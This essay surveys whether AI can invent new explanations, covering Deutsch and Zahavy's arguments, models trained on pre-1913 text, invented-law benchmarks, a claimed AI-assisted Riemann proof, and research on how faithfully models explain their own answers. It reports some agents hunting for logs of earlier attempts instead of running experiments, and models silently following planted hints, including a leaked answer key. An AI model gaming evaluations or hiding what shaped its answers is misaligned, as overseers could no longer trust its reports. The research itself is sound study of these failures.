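Deutsch holds that a general intelligence creates explanations that past data don't contain. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him saying that science is "not about extracting theories from data". Like Popper, he thinks scientists notice a problem, guess at explanations, then criticise and test them. A system that only finds patterns in existing text wouldn't do this, however well it predicted.

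In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test to Deutsch. Suppose a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling general relativity with quantum mechanics, and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, so he isn't claiming that no machine could ever invent a new explanation.

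The claim is hard to apply to less spectacular cases because "contain" is ambiguous. In one sense, data never contain a general theory, because no set of observations logically implies one. Even a program that draws a curve through ten points goes beyond the data in this sense. In a looser sense, the writings of 1907 contained much of general relativity, including the geometry of curved spaces and a successful field theory of electromagnetism to imitate. Deutsch's claim depends on a kind of novelty that Einstein achieved and curve-fitting doesn't, and this novelty may come in degrees.

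Deutsch also thinks that choosing one's own problems is central to human thought, but that is separate from inventing explanations. Einstein began working on gravity while writing a review article that the physicist Johannes Stark had commissioned. He went well beyond the commission, but general relativity would explain just as much even if Stark had asked for it.

### Zahavy's missing inference

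Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, is more specific about what models lack. He starts from three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished:

| Inference | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rain wets the street, and it has rained | The street is wet |
| Induction | On many days it rained and the street was wet | Rain wets the street |
| Abduction | Rain wets the street, and the street is wet | It has probably rained |

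Only deduction guarantees its conclusion, since a street cleaner could also have wet the street. Abduction can also propose a new rule, and this is the kind that matters for Zahavy's argument:

1. Einstein can't have reached general relativity by induction, because almost no data conflicted with Newton's theory.
2. He can't have deduced its axioms, because axioms are where deductions start.
3. So he must have reached them by abduction, and he did it by imagining physical experiences.
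4. Language models have no physical experience to draw on.
5. Therefore they can't invent a theory like general relativity.

The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy accepts that models can perform ordinary abduction, as when a doctor picks the disease that best fits the symptoms. He says they cannot perform "manipulative abduction", in which someone acts on a real or imagined situation to invent a cause that no text has described.

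Einstein imagined a physicist in a sealed box that accelerates steadily through empty space. When the physicist lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor reaches both at once, so they seem to fall together, as they would under gravity in a vacuum. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally equivalent.

### Was there nothing to learn from?

Zahavy argues that training an AI to reduce its errors would have given it no reason to replace Newton's theory, because the theory's predictions were already nearly perfect. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan.

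But a theory can fit the data and still leave something unexplained. In Newton's theory, a body's mass appears in two roles. Its inertial mass m₁ measures how strongly it resists acceleration, and its gravitational mass m₂ measures how strongly gravity pulls it:

m₁a = m₂g, so a = (m₂/m₁)g

All bodies fall at the same rate only if m₂/m₁ is the same for all of them. By Zahavy's own account, Newton had confirmed that this ratio is constant to one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later did so to one part in a billion. Newton's theory is consistent with this but doesn't explain it. Einstein called it an "uncommonly peculiar experimental law" and said his idea gave it a deep physical meaning. So he had a well-measured, surprising fact to explain, which is where abduction is supposed to start.

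Zahavy is right that this fact produced no prediction error. But training needs errors to adjust a network's weights, and a trained model can work on a puzzle in its prompt without changing its weights. He considers the reply that Einstein was simplifying physics by treating inertia and gravity together, and answers that the simplicity became visible only after years of abandoned equations. That is a good reason to think the search was hard, but people had to make the same search. Data also helped guide the search. Einstein's 1913 version gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, which was one sign that it was wrong, and the version of November 1915 gave the right orbit.

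Zahavy also concedes more than he seems to notice. He thinks an AI could spot the clash between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and the field theory of electromagnetism. He calls proposing a field theory of gravity by imitating Maxwell's equations "fundamentally a deduction". By his own definition, this isn't a deduction, because nothing about electromagnetism guarantees that gravity works in a similar way. If a model can make this proposal, it can already do part of what he says it can't.

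The argument is weakest where it turns Einstein's use of imagination into a general requirement. Einstein did say that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but one physicist's method doesn't show that no other method would work. He had also never stood in an accelerating box in empty space. A model that can run code could simulate the box using Newton's laws, and the simulated hammer and feather would reach the floor together. The model would still have to infer from the simulation that acceleration and gravity should be treated as equivalent, just as Einstein had to infer it from the sensations he imagined.

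As a remedy, Zahavy proposes a simulated world in which an AI can act, as in Google DeepMind's Genie. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues, by contrast, that if systems grounded mainly in language kept producing new scientific results, that would suggest that the reasoning behind those results doesn't depend on an explicit world model.

### Rediscovering relativity

One way to test this argument is to train a model only on what people knew before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed giving an AI all knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it produces general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (described in Zhang, 2026, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*). The examiners would have to exclude later knowledge, state the problem without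 hinting at the answer, and supply the results of any experiment that scientists of the time could have performed.

Einstein published his idea about acceleration and gravity in the 1907 review article, so Hassabis's test, which uses training text from before 1911, would give the model that idea. The test would then mostly cover the long search for the right equations, which Zahavy thinks a model could carry out. A test of Zahavy's claim would need training text that stops before 1907.

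Researchers have now trained several models on old text alone. Asking a modern model to pretend it is 1900 is no substitute, because, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, point out, this doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. In Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), *A Language Model from 1913*, the researchers introduced their own model, TypewriterLM, and compared it with others, including Michael Hla's GPT-1900 and Talkie, by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford:

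| Model | Parameters | Latest training text | Earlier events recalled | Easy school science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% | 55.8% |

To get credit for recalling an event, a model had to give the right year and add something true that wasn't in the question. The science questions were multiple choice, so guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model smaller than two of the three, scored 77.4%.

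These tests cover memory and schoolwork. Luo and colleagues didn't test whether TypewriterLM could rediscover relativity. A failure would have been uninformative, because a model that recalls 6% of major historical events and misses more than half of easy science questions is unlikely to have learned the physics of 1913 well enough to identify its flaws. Of the three models, only GPT-1900 has a cutoff early enough to test Zahavy's claim, and it did worst at science. Talkie's training text runs to 1930, when general relativity was already famous.

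Part of the weakness comes from the tests being written in modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54%, leaving TypewriterLM still well behind. The limited supply of text from before 1913 is a deeper problem, because nobody can produce more. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens, nearly all from Harvard's library books, and only 0.13% came from Royal Society papers. All the training text was in English, but Einstein published in German.

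Later knowledge also gets into the models. TypewriterLM answered that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this to a series on American minerals that began in 1882. The library's catalogue gave only the series' first year, so later volumes were included by mistake. An earlier version of the model had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a journal of the House of Representatives that began in 1789. Talkie correctly named the American president of 1936, and in one run described the New Deal of 1933.

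Such leaks are rare, with at most 0.1% of later events leaking in any of the models by the strict standard. That may be low enough for a historian, but a single article on relativity could ruin a rediscovery test. Later knowledge can also leak in through post-training. GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers written by a modern model, and Talkie's post-training used feedback from AI. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers built from words in the old source passages, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this".

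Smaller experiments have tested for simpler discoveries. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 110 million parameters trained on text that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. It occasionally wrote that the Earth moves, but never reasoned coherently to a sun-centred system. The paper suggests that a model this small can't keep an explanation consistent over several sentences. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, found that models the size of GPT-2 didn't discover zero when trained on arithmetic without it, though they improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples. Training on language first roughly halved the number of examples needed. These results are evidence about small models, and extending them to the leading models of late 2026 requires a separate argument.

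### Disguising the discovery

Researchers can test a much stronger model if they disguise a discovery instead of removing it from the training text. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles without their technical terms and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. The risk is that a model still recognises the discovery.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) illustrates this risk. The researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival theories, such as Einstein's theory and Hendrik Lorentz's older ether theory, and asked which reinterpreted the existing physics. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names, but 48% of the time, about chance, when every name was replaced.

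The exception was relativity, where the model was right every time under any disguise. The formula contains

1/√(1 − v²)

which is recognisable whatever one calls the variable. The experiment was small, with 60 trials in each condition, and choosing between two theories is easier than inventing one. But it is a good reason not to credit a model with rediscovering relativity from a puzzle that keeps the original algebra. It also shows that the model's success with the real names owed a great deal to memory.

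### Worlds with invented laws

A model cannot remember laws that the experimenters have made up themselves. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) built five simulated worlds with such laws at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. There was one world each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, and each had about five rules unlike those on Earth and between three and six instruments. One copy of a language model proposed hypotheses, another chose which to test, and a third ran the experiments. After up to 24 hours of this, the system submitted a theory.

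GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. In each of the other three worlds, neither model found more than three rules, and there were some rules that no model found. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, so the researchers isolated the runs from one another.

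The scoring was generous because it counted only the best of three attempts in each world and did not penalise false rules. A system that found three rules and made up two more would score the same as one that found only those three. Deutsch thinks that criticising guesses matters as much as making them, but this score doesn't measure whether a system rejects its false guesses. ARIA is undecided about the old complaint that models can't invent new categories or hypotheses, and has asked for experiments that could settle it.

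Zhang's test covered more of the criticism. Models had to read 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of what happens in an imaginary world, work out its rules, use them to predict new cases and review their own work. In one world, force was proportional to speed instead of acceleration (F = mv), so a cart stopped as soon as you stopped pushing it. Another followed Aristotle's physics, and a third, Decay World, had invented laws in four areas. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 trials in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in the third.

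In Decay World, the models nearly always predicted the right direction of change, so they had grasped something of the new laws, but they often got the amount wrong by reverting to ordinary physics. When they reviewed a trial that contained an earlier mistake, they reported no mistake at least two-thirds of the time.

The newest and hardest of these tests is in *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). Before fitting any numbers, a scientist has to decide what a theory should include. Physicists call this trial form an ansatz, and *Unsatz* generated 80 systems for which the model had to supply one. In one system, two populations of organisms seemed to compete because each lived on a hidden resource that the other used up. Nothing in the prompt revealed this. The model chose experiments within a limited budget and wrote down possible equations, and a separate program found the best coefficients.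 The final equations then had to predict new experiments, including much longer runs and interventions that weren't available to the model. For systems without randomness, the average error had to be under a tenth of the system's natural variation, even on the worst group of tests.

GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and seven other models solved between 17 and 24. On the 64 systems without randomness, GPT-6 Astra solved 39, while all the conventional methods combined solved 14. Models often failed even though their data were good enough. In 268 of the 490 failures, the true equations passed the tests once the program had fitted them to the data the model had collected. Models also tended to keep changes that fitted the existing data better, even when they made new predictions worse.

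These successes are strong evidence against the claim that models can't posit an unobserved cause unless someone has already written about it. Nobody had written about these systems, and in most of the subject areas the researchers excluded any whose equations matched one of 300 named laws. Still, Ji and colleagues supplied the mathematical vocabulary, and hidden resources are a familiar idea in ecology. A critic can rightly say that the models combined known ideas in a new way. But Einstein took his geometry from Bernhard Riemann, so the critic has to say how new the ideas in an explanation must be for the explanation to count as new.

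A better objection is that the test rewards prediction. Of the 230 final answers that passed, 224 differed from the true equations in their terms, and 25 had a different number of hidden quantities. Some of these differences may only be different ways of writing the same equations. But an answer with the wrong hidden quantities may predict very well and still be wrong about why the system behaves that way.

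### A proof without an explanation?

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis places all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, on one line. This gives the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but no paper. Five days later Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that both versions passed every check.

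Zahavy could accept all this, because he grants that models can deduce, and the hypothesis and the axioms were already given. But finding a deduction is much harder than checking one, since someone has to think of the intermediate steps. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador reports that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, writes that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. He compares Claude's approach to that of the chess computer Deep Blue, which won by searching deeper than any person could.

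If that is right, a less famous result is better evidence of invention. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that ChatGPT proved a conjecture for Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training, using a method no human had thought of. Experts believe the method may have further uses, which would make it closer to an explanation than a proof that settles only one question.

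A proof can establish that something is true without showing why. If two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, the remaining 62 squares can't be covered by 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. A computer could prove this by trying every arrangement. A short proof uses the colours of the squares. Every domino covers one black square and one white, but opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. The proof checker Lean would accept either proof, but only the second explains why the covering fails and shows that removing any other two squares of the same colour would have the same effect.

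De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians want proofs that they can understand and share and that give them insight. In principle, a reader can check an ordinary proof without trusting anyone, but a computer can check a formal proof that no person understands. De Toffoli and Duede are right that passing such a check doesn't make a proof explanatory. "Empty" goes too far, though, because mathematicians had already proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results now hold without that assumption.

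The proof's length is also a poor guide to whether it contains an idea people could grasp. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later admitted to making it long for fun and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. Sernau's version is more than 200 times shorter, but at 76,000 lines of Lean it is still not something a mathematician can read for insight.

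So far, mathematicians have said more about what the proof means for their profession than about what it taught them about primes. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) suggests that it may be mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to the unexpected move with which the program AlphaGo surprised Go experts in 2016. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof.

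Rubinstein has gone further towards an explanation. With help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, he is writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It shows that the hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that he proves from published theorems. The guide then reduces the inequality to thirteen statements in classical terms. The Lean proof is complete, but the guide doesn't yet prove any of the thirteen outright. Mathematicians can therefore see which inequality the proof mainly depends on, but the guide can't yet fully explain why it holds.

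## Whether a model can explain its own answers

A self-explanation is a model's account of how or why it produced its own answer. A good explanation of the tides mentions the Moon's gravity, which a model can get from any textbook. But if you ask the model why it answered "the Moon", a good reply has to mention whatever in the prompt or the network produced that answer, and no textbook describes that. So a model could explain the tides well even if it explains its own answers badly.

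### More text of the same kind

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that models can't do the second at all:

1. A true explanation of a model's output reflects the process that produced it, such as the training data, weights or internal activity involved.
2. A model that is asked to explain its output simply runs again and predicts more text.
3. The second run has no access to the process behind the first.
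4. Therefore the new text isn't a true explanation of the output, however convincing it sounds.

Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe. His example is the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases. The lawyers treated this reply as a check on the earlier answer, although it was only another output of the same kind.

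The second premise is true but proves little on its own, because everything a model writes is predicted text, including its correct answers. The argument depends on the third premise, which is doubtful. If the earlier exchange is still in the prompt, the network can draw on its internal activity at those earlier tokens as well as on the words. The process that produced an answer could therefore inform the model's explanation of it, and experiments have to settle whether it does.

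### Adding 36 and 59

A language model can give a false explanation of how it did even a simple sum. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes, one that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit exactly, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

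Anthropic suggests that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It could learn to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but it had to learn to add "in its head" without such a guide. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the network's computation, so the researchers may have missed other steps. Still, the model's explanation left out both of the routes they found.

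The same model sometimes gave a true account. When it worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, the researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, inside the network too. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. A reader who saw only the text would have had trouble telling these cases apart.

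### Hints that go unmentioned

Tracing how a model processes even a short prompt takes hours of human work, so many researchers use a quicker test. They add a hint that points to a particular answer and check whether the model switches to that answer. If it does, the hint was presumably part of the cause, and a full explanation should mention it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints towards a wrong answer. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and a third to unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the written reasoning as acknowledging the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases. By model, the rate ranged from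 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. By hint, it was 79.4% for the answer key and 35.5% for the supposed earlier conversation.

These figures depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to other models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint, the first method gave 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%, probably because Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the second method needed only a phrase like "the professor believes". Some switches may also have been due to chance, since adding almost any sentence to a prompt can change an unstable answer.

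Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, used keywords to compare the models' reasoning with the final answers that users see. This covered 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer:

| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning doesn't | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The percentages are rough, because words on the list such as "consistent" and "source" can appear by chance. The 55.4% is also weaker evidence of false self-explanation than it may seem. The prompt told models to select one answer, so a final answer that omits the hint may not be an explanation. The 11.8% is more troubling, because in those cases the hint seems to have changed the answer without appearing anywhere in the text.

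Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. A network's computation is spread over many parts, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave things out. In tests on three small models, they took cases where the written reasoning hadn't mentioned the hint and replaced that reasoning with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many of their settings, and up to 60% in one. They also found that reasoning can carry part of a hint's effect on the answer without mentioning the hint.

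This is good evidence that the written steps can help produce an answer. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before it answers, that schoolbook description of its method may be largely true. Sarkar's argument fits explanations given after the answer much better than reasoning written before it.

Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try many times. One model mentioned the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts in close to 90% of cases. It may still have mentioned the hint rarely, because a model that did so in only 13% of attempts would do so at least once in 16 independent attempts 89% of the time. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference.

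Incompleteness is also a poor excuse for an explanation that omits what changed the answer. Suppose a model answers A, then switches to C after reading about the professor. A page of sound chemistry that doesn't mention the professor doesn't answer the question "Why C and not A?"

### Predicting the next answer

Another test is whether a model's explanation of its own answer helps predict what it will do in other cases. If the explanation cites a patient's age as a reason for diagnosing heart disease, the model should be less likely to give that diagnosis to a much younger patient with the same symptoms. This test applies Woodward's account of explanation to the model itself.

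Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, built a benchmark on this idea. It has yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions, that have no objectively right answer, so the predictor can't succeed just by knowing the subject. GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the model's answers, either with or without its explanations of them, and then had to predict the probability that the model would say yes to a new question. If the true probability is p and the prediction is q, the error is

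p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Predicting 60% when the truth is 80% gives an error of about 0.09, and a perfect prediction gives 0. For one of the two models tested, the average error was 0.10 with or without its explanations. For the other, the explanations raised the average error from 0.08 to 0.10, and nearly all of the increase came from one topic.

Both models were small even for 2023. The test was also demanding, because GPT-4 was never given an explanation of the answer it had to predict and had to infer a general principle from explanations of other answers. Three other methods of explanation, including two that used the network's attention or gradients, didn't help on average either. The result is evidence that those two models explained themselves badly, but not that self-explanation is worse than the other methods.

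More recent models do better on an easier version of the test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, many of them medical or financial. A predictor saw the model's answer to one case and guessed its answer to the other, with and without the model's explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

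gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 30%. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Much of this gain doesn't require any access to the process behind the answer. The gain was almost as large when the explanation came from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family it was 31.7%, compared with 35.9% for the models' own explanations, and the difference was smaller in the other four families. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as a sign of privileged self-knowledge. It may be, but a model could also explain its own answers slightly better because it relies on the same general assumptions about heart disease each time it runs, which wouldn't require access to how it reached a particular answer.

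Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

Looking inside the network doesn't necessarily produce better explanations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd responses to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a short program would return in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30. They then gave another model three tools that read the network's internal activity and asked it to predict which edits would change the behaviour.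 None of the tools helped. Their outputs often included both the cause and the behaviour, but rarely identified one as the cause of the other. Sarkar's first premise is that explanations should draw on internal activity, but drawing on it isn't enough to make them useful.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own answer. The models improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt they hadn't been trained on. Training them to write explanations had weaker and more mixed results.

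### Noticing an internal change

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to some of their own mental states. You can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself eat. To test whether a model has anything similar, researchers have to rule out that it is just reading its own text, as an outsider could. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly reported its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. But another model given only the prompt and the sentence could work out the temperature just as well, so the correct report did not show privileged access.

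Van Duijn and colleagues report that when Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that models' stated judgements of grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model could detect edits to its own activations. He recorded the activity that a word such as "constellations" produced, added it to the network during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, and then named the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, since superseded, succeeded in about 20% of trials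 at the best setting, and reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything but mentioned the ocean in the same reply.

A second experiment bears more directly on Sarkar's argument. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, and Claude called it an accident. When he also added the activity for "bread" to the network before that point, Claude accepted the word as intended. The conversation contained the same words both times, so the difference must have come from the earlier internal activity. This is evidence against the premise that a later run of the model has no access to activity from earlier runs. Such access can also mislead the model, since Claude hadn't chosen the word in either case.

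*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that models can't reliably tell tampering with their internal activity from odd changes to the prompt, so they may be detecting only that something is unusual. *Latent Introspection* (2026) answers part of this objection. It found that a 32-billion-parameter model's responses carried information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. The model couldn't have provided that information just by detecting that something was unusual.

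Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked three small models where an injection had occurred. On average, the models identified the correct one of ten positions 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. These rates probably overstate the models' ability, because the researchers had picked concepts that the models located well. One model also raised many false alarms, and under one way of labelling the positions it correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection. But the study also traced the reports to a few components of the network that attend to the place where the change occurred. When the researchers redirected these components to another place, the models most often reported that place instead.

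So models have some access to some of their internal states. But noticing an injected word is much easier for a model than knowing why it answered 95, which requires identifying which of its many internal states caused that answer. These experiments didn't test whether models can do that.

### People misreport themselves too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people also misreport the causes of their choices. If giving a false account of one's own reasons showed an inability to explain anything, people couldn't explain anything either. Comsa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), cite Nisbett and Wilson among those who doubt that people's access to their own minds is as direct as philosophers have supposed. Comsa and Shanahan propose a modest standard for models, under which a self-report is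 introspective if it is accurate and the state it describes helped cause it. Claude's successes with injected words arguably meet this standard, but its account of adding 36 and 59 doesn't.

The comparison with people weakens Sarkar's first premise. Sarkar himself notes that people seldom explain what they do by describing neurons, and that their explanations usually work well enough. It would be unfair to demand that a model describe its weights and activations, but it is fair to expect it to mention the professor, just as we would expect a student to say whom they copied an answer from. The comparison doesn't show that models are as reliable as people, because Young tested no people on the same questions.

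Sarkar's title is therefore too strong, but his practical warning is sound. A model's explanation of its own answer can be true and can help people predict what the model will do, but a convincing explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. People who need to know whether the professor's opinion affected the answer can find out more reliably by removing it from the prompt and asking again.

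None of this supports the broader claim that models can't explain. The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 misdescribes how Claude reached the answer but correctly explains why the sum is 95. People often want that second kind of explanation. Sarkar gives the example of a system that writes spreadsheet formulas on request. Its users mostly need to know what the formula does and how it works, and they can check that explanation against the spreadsheet without knowing anything about the model.

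## How explanations are scored, and which claims a benchmark can test

Users can check an explanation of a spreadsheet formula by trying out the formula, but marking an explanation of the tides or of a war requires another method. In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) propose asking people and machines what, why and what-if questions about a phenomenon.

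### Three kinds of question about a pendulum

The proposal builds on the work of the philosopher Henk de Regt, one of its four authors. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, doesn't contradict itself and rests on a theory they find intelligible. One sign that a theory is intelligible is that they can tell roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. For example, a physicist knows at once that lengthening a pendulum will slow it down.

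De Regt's criterion gives a yes or a no, and Barman and colleagues turn it into a matter of degree. How well someone understands a phenomenon depends on how much relevant information they have, how well they can explain it, and how many correct answers they can give about what would happen if things were different. One of their examples of a phenomenon is a pendulum 5 metres long with a 2-kilogram weight. For small swings, the time it takes to swing there and back is

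T = 2π√(L/g) = 2π√(5/9.8) ≈ 4.5 seconds

where L is the length. A test on this pendulum might include these questions:

| Kind | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What | How long does a full swing take? | About 4.5 seconds |
| Why | Why does it swing more slowly than a 1-metre pendulum? | At the same angle, its weight has further to travel, but gravity speeds it up no faster |
| Why | Why would a 4-kilogram weight take just as long? | Gravity pulls it twice as hard, but there is twice as much mass to move |
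| What if | What if the string were 1.25 metres long? | The time would halve, because the length is a quarter of what it was |
| What if | What if the string snapped at the bottom of a swing? | The weight would fly off sideways and fall in a curve |

Someone who had only memorised the formula could answer the question about the shorter string but not the one about the snapped string, because the formula has no variable for whether the string is intact. Using an explanation well also means knowing when it no longer holds. For example, if the pendulum starts from horizontal, a full swing takes about 18% longer than the formula predicts.

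A reviewer suggested that what-if questions would be enough, but Barman and colleagues kept the other two kinds because a system that fails every what-if question may still know the facts and be able to explain some of them. The total score therefore depends on how many marks each kind carries. If what-questions carried 60% of the marks, a searchable encyclopedia could score 60% without explaining anything. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) makes this dependence explicit by defining understanding relative to a set of questions and their weights, which can reflect how common, important or difficult each question is.

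### Judging by ability

Barman and colleagues, who hold an ability-based account of understanding, reply to critics such as the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who doubts that language models understand anything because they don't reason as brains do. They argue that nobody has shown that understanding couldn't arise from a different mechanism. Teachers also judge what pupils understand from their answers and exercises, without examining their brains.

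They add that understanding differs from having true beliefs. Scientists understand real pendulums using a formula that ignores air resistance and the weight of the string, and so is strictly false of every real pendulum. On this view, understanding depends on skill in using such a formula. People can feel that they understand without having this skill, so the feeling is a poor guide.

These are good reasons not to rule out machines in advance, but they don't show that understanding consists only in ability. An idealised formula still represents the pendulum, so the argument from false theories is compatible with a model-based account. The comparison with pupils has the same weakness as treating GPT-4's bar exam score like a law graduate's.

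On a model-based account, even a perfect score on the pendulum test would be only indirect evidence of understanding. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that designing a benchmark for each account of understanding would miss the point. A big enough table like LOOK-UP could pass any finite test, though Barman and colleagues can reply that examiners should ask new questions.

The two accounts may be closer in practice than in theory. An examiner who writes what-if questions about a pendulum has to decide that the length of the string matters and the colour of the weight doesn't, and so already has a model of the pendulum in mind. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the accounts converge for this reason.

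Barman and colleagues proposed a framework for a test and called on scientists in each field to write the questions. Two tests from 2026 show how explanations can be scored.

### Marking the causal account

*The Illusion of What If* introduces WhatIfBench, a set of 220 questions about how things would have gone if something had been different. The set has 113 questions about science and technology, 79 about history and society, and 28 that mix the two. Nobody knows what would have happened in most of these cases, so the benchmark scores the causal account in each answer rather than the outcome it predicts.

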